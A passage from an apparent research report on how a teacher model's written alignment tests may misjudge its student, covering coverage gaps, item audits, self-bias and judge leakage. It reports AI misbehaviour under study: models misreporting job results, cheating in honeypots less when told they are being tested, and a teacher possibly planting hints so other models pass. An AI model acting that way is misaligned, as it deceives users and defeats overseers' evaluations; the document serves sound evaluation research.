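An author whose misses correlate less with T's isn't always a better choice. Suppose T misses 20% of faults. If the author misses 10% and the correlation (φ) is 0.3, then 5.6% of faults get past both. If the author misses 30% and φ is only 0.1, then 7.8% do. The same arithmetic limits what a developer can gain by combining several authors.

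Gorbett and colleagues found something similar in practice when they tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims. They used classifiers that read each model's internal activations, and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but joint acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Joint acceptance varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. A developer choosing a second author should therefore check what that author misses, because coming from a different model family is only weak evidence that it will catch what the first author missed.

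### Checking coverage against an outside list

Comparing authors with each other can't reveal what they all miss. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point formally about judges. An error they all share leaves their disagreement unchanged, so their scores can't identify it without an external reference or further assumptions. The shared error can be large. In *Wrong Together* (2026), an analysis of models that simulate users, 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all the simulators.

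Logical consistency sometimes provides a partial check. If a model agrees both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72, one of its answers must be wrong, and Gorbett and colleagues point out that an assessor can see this without an answer key. But this check can't reveal a scenario that T never wrote, because a missing scenario doesn't contradict anything. To find it, the assessor needs a list of what the suite should contain.

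The list should come from people outside T's pipeline, which in the invented example also excludes the staff who briefed T for both training and testing. They can build and use it as follows:

1. Before looking at T's items, they list the parts of the construct. They draw on incidents (such as complaints from users who discovered a false report), on theory about how a report can mislead, and on a sample of the work that S does in real use.
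2. They use the sample to estimate how much of the relevant work falls under each part.
3. Two people separately assign every item to a part, then discuss their disagreements. They read the items themselves, because labels supplied by T could hide the same gaps.
4. They count the items under each part, including the parts with none.

For T's suite, the result might look like this. All the figures are invented.

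| Part of misreporting | Why it is on the list | T's items | Share of relevant use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a failed check as passed | Incidents | 210 | 40% |
| Reporting a skipped step as done, in a short job | Incidents | 120 | 20% |
| Giving a figure that the data does not support | Incidents and theory | 70 | 10% |
| Misstating what happened in a job of several days | Sample of use | 0 | 18% |
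| Passing on another agent's false report without checking it | Sample of use | 0 | 9% |
| Leaving a true but misleading impression | Theory | 0 | 3% |

T's 400 items cover parts that make up 70% of relevant use. Suppose the 2% failure rate is right for those parts. If u is the failure rate in the remaining 30%, the overall rate is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × u. T's suite provides no evidence about u, which could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate could be anything from 1.4% to 31.4%.

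It is implausible that S fails every time in the missing parts, but ruling that out takes evidence from outside the suite, or at least an argument that S behaves similarly across the parts. Sampling error matters much less. Replacing the 2% with its full confidence interval, 0.9% to 3.9%, only widens the range for the overall failure rate to between 0.6% and 32.7%. Adding more items of the same kinds would not reduce the 30-point gap that comes from the missing parts. The 2% result alone would guarantee an overall rate below 5% only if the suite covered about 97% of relevant use.

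A few items that cover the missing parts help more. Suppose someone adds 50 scenarios that represent those parts in their proper proportions, and S passes all of them. At 95% confidence, the failure rate in those parts would be below about 6%, and the top of the range would fall from 31.4% to roughly 3.1%.

The list will have gaps, so "70% covered" means 70% of the use that someone thought to list. One check is to set some incidents aside while drafting the list, then see whether they fit under its headings. If 6 of 60 reserved incidents don't fit, the list misses about a tenth of the incidents that people notice, and it may miss a larger share of those that go unnoticed.

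Another check uses the method ecologists use to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Suppose two groups draft lists separately, with 12 and 10 entries, and 8 entries appear on both. Together they found 14 parts. If the lists are independent, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, so about one part is still missing. But groups that think alike will overlap more, which makes this estimate too low. People have correlated errors too, so a group that includes auditors, support staff and heavy users of S will probably do better than one made up of alignment researchers.

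### How well existing tests cover safety

Gaps in T's suite would not be unusual. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of 210 safety benchmarks, or 81%, tested only known kinds of risk with fixed triggers, such as a set of prompts for getting round a model's safeguards. Another 33 searched for new examples of known risks. Five examined problems familiar from other machine-learning research but rarely tested as safety risks, and two looked for unanticipated failures. Yu and colleagues recommend that every benchmark document the risks it leaves out, but found that only 72, or 34%, did so explicitly.

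These categories describe how a benchmark looks for risks, so they don't show what share of real use each one covers. Human-written tests share the problem, since their authors also tend to write about known risks. T's suite differs in that its gaps are likely to coincide with gaps in S's training.

Assessors have no standard list to borrow. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies of evaluation and safety, and its sources did not identify a single broad safety protocol that developers apply consistently across leading models. Published taxonomies can suggest headings, but a developer still has to decide which ones matter for S's work.

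Counting items under each heading can also make coverage look better than it is. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two human-written reading tests, CondaQA, which tests reasoning about negation, and DROP, which tests reasoning about quantities. After many rounds of prompt revisions, about 73% of the generated CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions followed the original guidelines. Sixteen language researchers compared generated material with the human-written originals and often preferred the generated versions.

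Gill and colleagues then kept only the valid items with clear answers and gave five models both the human-written and the generated questions. On DROP, every model scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated questions. On CondaQA, the gains ranged from less than 1 point to 14 points, and GPT-4o moved from last of the five on the human-written questions to first on the generated ones. The exception was Llama 3.3, which did worse on the generated CondaQA when it had to answer every version of a question correctly.

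The researchers suggest that generated items may follow systematic patterns or lack the creativity of human authors. Their prompts, which broke the writing into small steps, may also have made the questions easier. They did not compare how widely the two versions covered their subjects, and reading tests are very different from scenarios about deception. But an alignment item could easily go wrong in the same way. Suppose T writes a scenario in which the log ends with a large warning that three tests failed, and the user asks directly whether they passed. The scenario belongs under "reporting a failed check as passed", and a reviewer would accept it. But the developer would learn little from it about what S does when the failure is on line 4,000 and the user only asks for a quick update.

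## Inspecting the items the teacher wrote

Besides being too easy, a scenario can have the wrong scoring rule or give away the expected answer. Someone has to inspect the items to find these two defects. Educational testers have been checking computer-written questions since before chatbots could write them, and much of what they learned applies to T's scenarios.

### From templates to language models

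Mark Gierl, Thomas Haladyna and other researchers proposed automatic item generation more than a decade ago as a cheap way to produce exam questions in bulk. Experts write an item model, a question with slots that a program fills. The simplest example is "a + b = ?" with different numbers each time. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) explains that the experts also have to model the thinking that a question requires, and that other experts usually review the output.

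A template for the invented suite might have slots for the job, the check that fails and the user's closing question. Ten jobs, eight failures and five questions would give 400 scenarios. The scoring rule belongs to the template, so a person who checks it once has checked it for all 400. But template-made items may be too similar in content and structure, and all 400 scenarios here would have the same plot.

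When a language model varies the plot, each item has its own scoring rule, and any of those rules could be wrong. Reviewers also can't keep up with the number of items. AI-GENIE, a method that Russell-Lasalandra, Christensen and Golino developed for questionnaires, therefore screens generated items before anyone answers them. A second model converts each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the method groups items with similar embeddings into clusters. It removes near-duplicates, then repeats the clustering on resampled data and drops items that don't stay in one cluster. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Music Generation Models with Generative Psychometrics* (2026) describes a case in which this approach predicted three dimensions of musical development, consistent with the structure other researchers had found empirically.

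But the result can depend heavily on the embedding model. In *What Reaches Expert Review*, Brooks (2026) had two language models write 32,000 statements about the "Big Five" personality traits, then screened the same statements with five embedding models to produce 40-item questionnaires for experts to review. Every questionnaire that Brooks could evaluate covered all the intended content. Yet under the more permissive of two selection rules, questionnaires from different embedding models typically had only 6 of their 40 items in common. Nobody answered the statements, so the study doesn't show which selection was best. It suggests that T's developer should use embeddings to flag similar scenarios for a person to read, not to choose which scenarios to keep.

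### What field testing adds to expert review

An expert can judge whether a question is clear and relevant and whether its answer key is right. But an expert can only guess whether stronger students will do better on it than weaker ones. To find out, testers give the question to real students, which they call field testing, and often analyse the answers with item response theory. A common version models the chance that a student of ability θ answers correctly as

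1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here β is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a student has an even chance of passing it, and α is its discrimination, how sharply that chance rises with ability. If α is close to zero, the item provides almost no information about ability, even if it looks sensible.

Isley, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams*, ran one of the largest field tests of generated questions. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote multiple-choice questions from each course's materials and judged them itself. Once it had approved 20, it ranked them by difficulty, and the exam used the hardest ten. In 71 college classes, 1,208 students took these exams. In 20 statistics classes, 478 students instead answered questions that experts had written for AP Statistics, a standardised exam. Students in all the classes took the same pre-test, which put them on one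 scale of ability.

| Measure | Generated questions | Expert-written questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that were correct | 60% | 39% |
| Average difficulty (β) | −0.45 | 0.35 |
| Average discrimination (α) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Average peak reliability of an exam | 0.79 | 0.72 |

With these averages, the formula gives a student of average ability (θ = 0) a 64% chance of answering a typical generated question correctly and a 40% chance for a typical expert-written one. The difference in discrimination could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.25. The difference in difficulty is too large to attribute to chance, and the generated questions were easier even though o3-mini had selected them as the hardest.

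The comparison has weaknesses. Isley and colleagues did not assign the exams at random, and only the statistics classes took expert-written questions, while the generated questions covered many subjects. They cite two smaller studies, with 36 and 207 participants, in which generated and human-written questions were similarly difficult. Discrimination was slightly lower for the generated questions in the first study and slightly higher in the second.

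Such tests are uncommon. Isley and colleagues cite a review of 60 papers on generating items with language models, most of which included no psychometric evaluation. According to *The creative psychometric item generator* (2024), the research has also dealt almost entirely with multiple-choice questions, which are much simpler than a scenario where an agent edits files and then writes a report.

Field testing is harder for alignment items than for exam questions. PISA, the international test of school pupils, needs 250 to 750 respondents per item in each country, according to *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (2024), which tests language models as cheap substitutes for students. T's developer doesn't need substitutes, because models are the real test-takers, but it may have only a dozen to test, many of them related. It also needs some that misreport often and some that rarely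 do. If every available model passes a scenario, the developer can't estimate the scenario's discrimination. The developer therefore has to rely on inspection more than an exam board would.

### The first large collection of model-written alignment tests

Models began writing alignment tests on a large scale in 2022, when Perez and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They generated 154 datasets on subjects including personality, politics and behaviours that might make an advanced AI dangerous.

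The questions on advanced AI are the most relevant here. Researchers wrote a description of each behaviour and some example questions, and a language model produced more in the same format. In a separate call, a model labelled the answer that displayed the behaviour. In the general method, a model also estimated the probability that each label was correct, so the researchers could keep the items with the most confident labels. Crowd workers then checked samples and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels across the datasets they examined.

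One item is a multiple-choice question about whether the model will ever be advanced enough to check its own code without human review. Choosing the option to start today counts as power-seeking. Such items measure a model's description of itself. The teacher's scenarios record what the system being tested does during a job, so they have more parts that can go wrong.

### What an audit of those items found

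The collection on advanced AI has about 24,500 questions in 16 categories. People wrote roughly a third of them, so researchers could compare the human-written and model-written questions in a 2024 audit. If both sets measured the same behaviour equally well, a model should have answered them similarly. The average gap between the sets was 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku, and the differences were statistically significant in 14 of the 16 categories. In the most extreme case, Haiku gave power-seeking answers to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

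The auditors also found that the answer keys for the power-seeking and wealth-seeking categories were entirely reversed. Reversing a key turns 12% into 88%, so if the auditors calculated Haiku's rates before correcting the key, much of the extreme 63-point gap could be a labelling error. The averages over 16 categories depend less on any one key.

The two sources also differed in their text. The auditors found that a simple classifier using embeddings of the questions could tell human-written from model-written ones with 99% accuracy, although people who read random samples found it hard to tell them apart. The auditors were not confident that this was a good measure, and they had tuned the analysis to separate the groups. Formatting may explain part of the result, since the human-written questions had consistent headings and always ended with "Answer:", while the model-written ones had varied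 headings and never ended that way.

The auditors then asked GPT-4o mini to rate every question from 1 to 10 for relevance, correct labels and freedom from confounding factors. They chose a judge from a different family than the model that had written questions because models tend to favour their own text. The model-written questions averaged 8.1, the researchers' own examples 7.5 and the other human-written questions 7.2.

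Finally, the auditors generated new questions with a more recent model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They improved the examples, varied the instructions and had the model write 40 questions at a time to reduce repetition. The new questions also averaged 8.1. Discarding those rated below 7 necessarily raised the average, to 8.5, because the same judge did both the discarding and the rating.

The gap in responses shrank to 2 or 3 points and the classifier's accuracy fell to 70%, but only when the auditors extracted topics from the human-written questions and told the model to write about them. That suggests the original gap arose partly because the two sets of questions covered different topics. The auditors left the topic instructions out of their final version because the human-written questions might not cover every topic that matters. Two measures of variety barely changed from the original model-written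 questions, with one rising by 2.9% on average and the other falling by 1%.

A large gap between the human-written and model-written questions shows that the two sets are not interchangeable, but it doesn't show which is better. Human authors can be careless, and they choose topics for their own reasons. The quality ratings favor the model-written questions, but a model judge may prefer model prose. A small gap doesn't prove that the questions are good, particularly after one source has borrowed the other's topics. If S fails 2% of T's scenarios and 9% of a set that people wrote, the developer should read both sets before deciding which figure to trust.

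### How to inspect the suite

The audit's findings suggest an order of work for T's 400 scenarios, starting with the cheapest checks:

1. Run a script to find duplicates, missing parts and stray formatting tags. Some of the audited questions appeared more than ten times, so one odd question could count ten times over. Other entries had answer options but no question.
2. Mix T's scenarios with some by other authors, hide who wrote each one, and give them to two people. Before seeing T's scoring rule, they write down what an honest and a dishonest response would look like. If they disagree with the rule, the rule may be wrong.
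3. Look for hints. Some audited options ended with "(CORRECT)" or "(DON'T PICK THIS)". In an agent scenario, the hint might be a file named "honesty_test" or a user who stresses three times that accurate reporting matters.
4. Compare each setting with records of real jobs. Real logs are long and untidy, and real users often don't ask the question that would expose a problem.
5. Run the scenarios on several models and list those that always produce the same result. Some will be sound scenarios that every model handles well, so a person has to read them before discarding any.
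6. Find out whether each scenario can produce both a pass and a failure, using the limit test described below.

If nobody has time to read all 400 scenarios, a random sample is still useful. A sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one example of a defect that affects 5% of the scenarios. The readers should also read all eight failed transcripts and a random selection of passes, because a judge can fail a transcript that should pass or pass one that should fail.

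In the audit's limit test, the auditors asked a model for the best possible response to an item and then the worst. For questions about power-seeking, they defined the term for GPT-4o mini and asked for the least and most power-seeking answers. When the model couldn't produce both, the question was often confusing, mislabelled or so extreme that the model refused to answer. Many of the wrong options in the self-awareness questions had the model claim human experiences, such as a love of spicy food, and models didn't choose them even when asked to.

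A good item can fail a limit test because the model refuses to act out bad behaviour or doesn't understand the behaviour well enough to do so. Better prompts widened the range by up to 35 percentage points on some datasets, so the instructions are sometimes the problem.

For T's suite, the assessor would tell a model to report everything truthfully in one run and to hide every problem in another. It's better to use a model other than S, because S might refuse to misreport, and the assessor would then learn nothing about the scenario. Suppose that in 150 of the 400 scenarios the judge records a pass even when the model is trying to deceive the user, perhaps because the scoring rule covers only outright lies. Those scenarios can't add to the failure count, so S's eight failures come from 250 working scenarios, a rate of 3.2% instead of 2%.

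Passing the limit test shows only that a scenario can detect misreporting. The overly easy scenario with a large warning at the end of the log would pass because a model can lie about the warning when told to.

### What the teacher's own review would miss

A developer might also ask T to inspect the items. Self-review catches some errors. In the study by Isley and colleagues, o3-mini rejected one of its own questions because the question asked about a laboratory course's report guidelines instead of biochemistry. The table is a rough guide to what T might miss. Its last column is inferred from T's roles, since none of these studies had a teacher review alignment items written for its own student.

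| Defect | Would T's review find it? | Better check |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates, missing parts, stray tags | Usually | A script |
| Obvious hints | Often, if the instructions mention them | A text search and human readers |
| A rule that excuses a real fault | Probably not, if T also accepts the fault in training | People who write their own rule first |
| An unrealistic setting | Probably not, if T's training scenarios have the same features | Records of real jobs |
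| A scenario that no model can fail | Not reliably by reading alone | The limit test |
| A scenario that is too easy | Probably not | Results from other models |

The third row is the most serious for T and S because T would check the rule by the same standard it used to grade S.

The auditors thought the hints they found were probably copied from training data, but they raised the more worrying possibility that a future model might deliberately write easy questions or hide hints to help other models pass. A developer that suspects T of doing this can't rely on T's review for anything, including the first two rows.

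### When the student recognises a test

A scenario can pass every check above and still give a misleading result if S realises it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. This awareness distorts results most when the model acts on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. An aware model can still be invariant, and its results would then be trustworthy.

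*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports how two of Anthropic's Claude models behaved in a honeypot, a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

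The result comes from a single environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line was also the most revealing of several changes from an earlier experiment, so a typical cue might have a smaller effect. It is an explicit sign of a test, whereas an author's style could at most hint at one. After a reader's comment, peralice withdrew the post's original title, which called the model "Very, Very Paranoid".

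Two of peralice's other observations bear on T's suite. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a wider set of honeypots. It hardly ever cheated in most of them, but it did cheat on an ordinary coding task that happened to have an exploitable flaw, so a low failure rate on deliberately built traps may not carry over to real work. peralice also thought at first that the graders had wrongly flagged honest runs, because the model's descriptions of its solutions looked fine, but the numbers in those descriptions differed from the ones in the code. A judge that read only S's summaries could be misled in the same way, so it needs the files and logs as well.

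There is other evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's evaluation awareness and decreased when they added it. In Google DeepMind's *AutoHoney* project, which placed automatically generated honeypots in real codebases, awareness usually suppressed scheming, although some models schemed despite recognising the test. OpenAI accepts that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

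None of this shows that students recognise their own teacher's items better than other authors' items. This is plausible because S has trained on T's writing, and the audit's classifier suggests that a machine can detect signs of authorship that people miss. But the classifier separated human from model text, which is easier than separating one model from another. S could also recognise T's style without recognising a test. If T wrote most of S's ordinary training examples, S might associate that style with routine work.

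A direct experiment would need a second teacher, U, with its own student. T and U would write scenarios from the same brief. Researchers would mix these scenarios with records of real jobs and ask both students which were tests. If S were better than U's student at spotting T's tests, but not at spotting U's, that would support the idea. Researchers would also have to measure whether S behaved differently when it recognized a test.

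T's developer can already run a simpler check by adding peralice's line to the scenarios. With only 8 failures in 400, a drop in the overall rate would be hard to detect, so the developer could run each of the eight failed scenarios 50 times with the line and 50 times without it. If S failed much less often with the line, that would mean it behaves better when told about a test, and its measured failure rate on any recognisable test is probably too low. If the rate stayed the same, testing might not affect S's behaviour, or S might have recognised T's scenarios as tests even without the line. To separate those explanations, the developer could rebuild the eight scenarios from real logs and user messages, keep the opportunity to misreport, and see whether S fails more often.

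## Measuring whether questions and judges favour the teacher's students

Inspecting the teacher's scenarios can uncover hints and faulty scoring rules, but it can't show how many extra passes the scenarios give the student. The student's advantage could come from the questions, the judge or both, so a comparison with other models has to vary the questions and the judge separately.

Most experiments have measured self-bias, the advantage a model gains on tests it wrote or scored. A few have tested whether judges favour students that learned from them. Nearly all of this work used capability tests or general chat questions.

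### Models that take their own tests

In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven language models write tests of mathematics and language understanding, then gave every test to all seven. Some tests are harder than others, so they divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test. A model's self-bias is this ratio on its own test minus the ratio on a human-written test of the same subject. Suppose the reference models average 60% on both tests, and a model scores 66% on its own and 60% on the human-written one. Its self-bias is 66/60 − 60/60, or 0.10.

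The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models scored 60%, these would equal about 6 and 3.5 percentage points. The human-written tests are an imperfect baseline, though. Some models did relatively badly on generated tests regardless of which model wrote them. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to leaked questions that had raised those models' scores on the human-written tests.

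They then changed one factor at a time to find the source of the advantage. They used OpenAI's o3-mini instead of human annotators where the experiment needed many new answers or paraphrases.

| Source of the advantage | What the model supplied | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | The answer key for human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Question domain | The questions, which o3-mini reworded and answered | 0.025 | 0.008 |
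| Style | A rewording of human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The effects overlap, so their sum is larger than the total. Wrong labels account for 67% of that sum in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. A wrong key can raise the score of the model that wrote it, and it lowers the scores of models that answer correctly. For example, if a model writes 54 as the key for 7 × 8, it gains a point when it repeats the mistake, and every model that answers 56 loses one. Goel and colleagues found that students don't repeat all of their teachers' mistakes, so S would probably gain less from T's wrong keys than T would.

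Yuan and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. Their method has several models pool their lists of topics, reword each other's questions, and reconsider their answer keys after seeing the other models' answers. It then combines the resulting tests, weighting them equally at first. The method computes every model's score on the combined test, gives more weight to tests whose results correlate with the combined results, and repeats until the weights settle.

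Averaged over three subjects and two ways of generating questions, self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. Most of the reduction in self-bias came from mixing authors. In mathematics, changing the topics, wording and keys lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Mixing authors equally then lowered it to 0.022, and the weighting lowered it to 0.014.

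The weighting could do harm in an alignment suite. If only one author writes about multi-day jobs, its results may differ from the others' because its questions reveal something theirs miss. The method would then give that author less weight.

### When the author also judges the answers

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of writing a test from the effect of judging it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that wrote each text scored its translations. The table gives the average ranks, where 1 is best and models can tie.

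| Author and judge | Gemini's rank | GPT-4.1's rank | Claude's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **1.22** | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.51 | **1.22** | 1.78 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.46 | 1.51 | **1.12** |

Each model ranked itself first. Xu and colleagues define self-bias here as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two, so a negative number means the model favours itself. Self-bias was −0.26 for Gemini, −0.29 for GPT-4.1 and −0.55 for Claude.

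When a separate translation-scoring model did the judging instead of the models that wrote the texts, the figures shrank to −0.12, −0.24 and −0.09. GPT-4.1's advantage therefore came mostly from the texts it wrote, and Claude's mostly from its judging. For all three models, writing and judging together produced significantly more bias than writing alone. Replacing only the judge could remove most of the bias for one teacher but little for another.

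The models seem to have had an advantage on texts they wrote themselves because those texts were repetitive. About 22% of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrases many times, and Gemini translated such texts better than the other models did. The bias from writing the texts was smaller among each model's 50 most varied texts than among its 50 least varied.

The bias was also much smaller when the models wrote in English, with no figure larger than 0.15 in either direction. On open-ended chat questions in English, it was close to zero for Gemini and Claude but −0.21 for GPT-4.1. That figure may partly reflect general leniency, because the other two models also ranked better on GPT-4.1's test than on their peers' tests, by 0.12 and 0.11.

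T presumably writes in English too, which suggests its prose will be varied. But a model that varies its sentences can still reuse a few plots when it has to invent a three-day job with realistic logs. Nobody has tested whether that kind of repetition helps a student.

Several capability tests published in 2026 found little advantage for models from the same family as the model that wrote the items. For *DevBench* (2026), a coding test, three models from different companies each generated 684 candidate items. After the researchers adjusted for the model being tested, the model that wrote the item and the type of task, the same-family effect was small and not statistically significant. *SemVerBench* (2026), which tests rules for choosing compatible software versions, also found no significant advantage, but it had only 60 items per family, too few to tell whether GPT-4.1's 10-point lead on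 its own family's items was due to chance.

Averages can hide large differences between models. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, models scored an average of only 0.5 points higher on tasks written by their own model family than on other tasks. For individual models, the gap ranged from −19 to +28 points. GLM-5.1 passed 71.9% of its own family's tasks but only 46.4% of the rest, though its family may have written easier tasks, which would explain some of that gap.

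The weaker results for coding make sense if wrong answer keys cause most self-bias, because running a program can often show whether an answer is right, while it is harder to determine whether a summary misleads its reader.

### Judges that score their own students

S did not write T's test, so experiments on students are closer to its situation. *Preference Leakage* reports the most detailed of these experiments. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. They used the pre-trained versions, which had not yet learned to follow instructions from another model's answers. The students then answered questions from two existing chat tests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the three teachers judged which student's answer was better.

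The leakage score compares how two teachers judge the same pair of students. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o awarded its own Mistral student 55.1% of the wins against Gemini's student, while Gemini awarded GPT-4o's student only 36.8%. The average is 45.95%, and GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above it. Gemini gave its own student 63.2% and GPT-4o gave that student 44.9%, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above their average. The leakage score is the mean of these two percentages, 18.4%. When two students are almost evenly matched, the score is close to the gap between the judges' win rates for the same student, which is 18.3 percentage points here.

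| Teachers compared | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| LLaMA and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

Leakage was common but not universal. The GPT-4o and LLaMA scores on Arena-Hard were not significantly above zero for either student. Pairing LLaMA with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gave averages near zero (−3.5% for Mistral and 0.9% for Qwen).

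The researchers used the GPT-4o and Gemini pair with Mistral, which averages 23.6% over the two chat tests, to find out what affects leakage:

- **Share of the teacher's data.** They mixed teachers' answers with human-written data or with data from other models. Leakage rose with the share of teachers' answers, and no safe threshold appeared.
- **Training method.** Leakage fell to 5.2% when the teachers supplied preference labels instead of answers. It was −2.7% when the students only saw a few of the teachers' answers in their prompts.
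- **Relation between judge and teacher.** When the teacher had itself learned from the judge, the average was 19.3% or 22.3%, depending on the prompts. It was 8.9% when the judge was a close relative of the teacher and 2.8% when it came from an older series in the same family.

The last result matters for J, the small judge that learned from T's answers. In the experiment, the teacher learned from the judge instead, but the high scores suggest that a judge can favour a student it didn't train directly.

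Much of the effect seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Yet the judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, and in a separate experiment, telling a judge to be impartial didn't help. Leakage was lowest on mathematics and higher on questions with more than one acceptable answer. Judging whether a report is honest is probably more like those open-ended questions than like mathematics.

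A smaller test did not find the effect. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) examines an AI coach for dental hygiene, whose training data came partly from Claude. If that data made a Claude judge more favourable, its scores should have risen relative to a GPT judge's as the students trained on more of it. None of the quality measures showed this in both students. The design is weaker than training students on different teachers' data, but the result is a reason not to assume that every teacher inflates its students' scores.

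Studies of how judges score safety-related answers also have mixed results, and they test whether judges favour their own model family rather than their students. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of psychological safety, a Gemini judge gave its own responses an average of 4.14, while two other judges gave the same responses 3.16. *CAREBench* (2026) found that judges were modestly less likely to call their own family's answers about child safety unacceptable, after adjusting for each judge's strictness. *DistressBench* (2026), which tests support for people in crisis, found no material self-preference. One of its judges appeared to favour its own family, but it was lenient with every model.

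Familiar wording may explain part of the preference where it exists. In *Who Judges Matters*, the same-family effect shrank by 61% but remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for how predictable each text was to the judge.

### What the experiments leave out

Yuan et al. and Xu et al. tested the models that wrote the questions. *Preference Leakage* tested students, but it kept the questions fixed and varied the judge. None of these studies measured whether a student does better on questions that its own teacher wrote.

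Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2025) came close to measuring this favouritism in *RoSE*. They trained small text classifiers on examples from one language model and tested them on examples written by other models, across 11 languages and three tasks. Of six teachers, the one whose classifier had the best average result was also the best on human-written tests in 20 of 33 cases. But they left out each classifier's results on its own teacher's examples, which are needed to measure favouritism. Sorting sentences by topic or sentiment is also very different from reporting honestly on a job.

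In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 both generated the scenarios for one set of misalignment tests and judged the transcripts. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) paired various auditor models with various models under test, but no auditor was the teacher of the model it tested. No study published by early December 2026 appears to have tested a student on alignment questions written by its own teacher and compared the result with that from another teacher's questions and student.

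### When the answer key is a view of good conduct

The answer key for an alignment question depends on a judgement about acceptable conduct, such as whether a summary may leave out a skipped check if the final result was right. A disputed answer therefore can't be settled by calculation, as it can in mathematics. If the teacher's judgement is mistaken, it can train its student to act on that judgement and then mark the student's behaviour correct.

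Yue and Vance (2026) show in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* how readily a student can pick up such a mistake, although they studied factual questions. They used reinforcement learning to train two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer a question or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if the grader accepted it and 0 if it didn't, and "I don't know" earned half a point.

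In one experiment, a strict language-model judge graded a Llama student's answers to 750 training questions. The student correctly answered 12 questions about capitals of former states, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the student refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, on questions that weren't in the training set. It still answered almost all questions about present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the student got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it still had the knowledge.

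Those few verdicts were the cause. In a version with a more lenient grader, changing only the verdicts on the 12 answers from accept to reject raised refusals from 5% to 90%. By contrast, when a judge accepted a wrong answer to a particular question, the student mostly memorised that answer for that question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions.

A misjudged category is therefore more worrying than scattered grading errors. Overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate did not reveal the lost category. A test scored by the same judge could make the student look better, because the judge gives half a point for a refusal and none for a correct answer it rejects.

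T's grades could likewise teach S a general rule about honesty, such as that a summary needn't mention skipped checks. To see how much T's view affects the result, the developer can score the same transcripts twice, once by T's rules and once by rules that outsiders write without seeing T's. In a hypothetical case, 8 of 400 transcripts fail by T's rules, and those 8 plus 12 more fail by the outsiders' rules. The failure rate rises from 2% to 5% although S's behaviour hasn't changed. The outsiders could be wrong, so people need to read the 12 disputed transcripts and decide what should count as a failure.

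### A crossed experiment with two teachers

To measure whether a teacher's items favour its student, researchers need at least two teachers. The experiment would run as follows:

1. Take two copies of one base model. Teacher A trains one copy and teacher B trains the other, with the same prompts, method and amount of data. The base model should not be more closely related to one teacher than to the other.
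2. Give A and B the same brief and have each write a suite of the same size.
3. Give both suites to both students.
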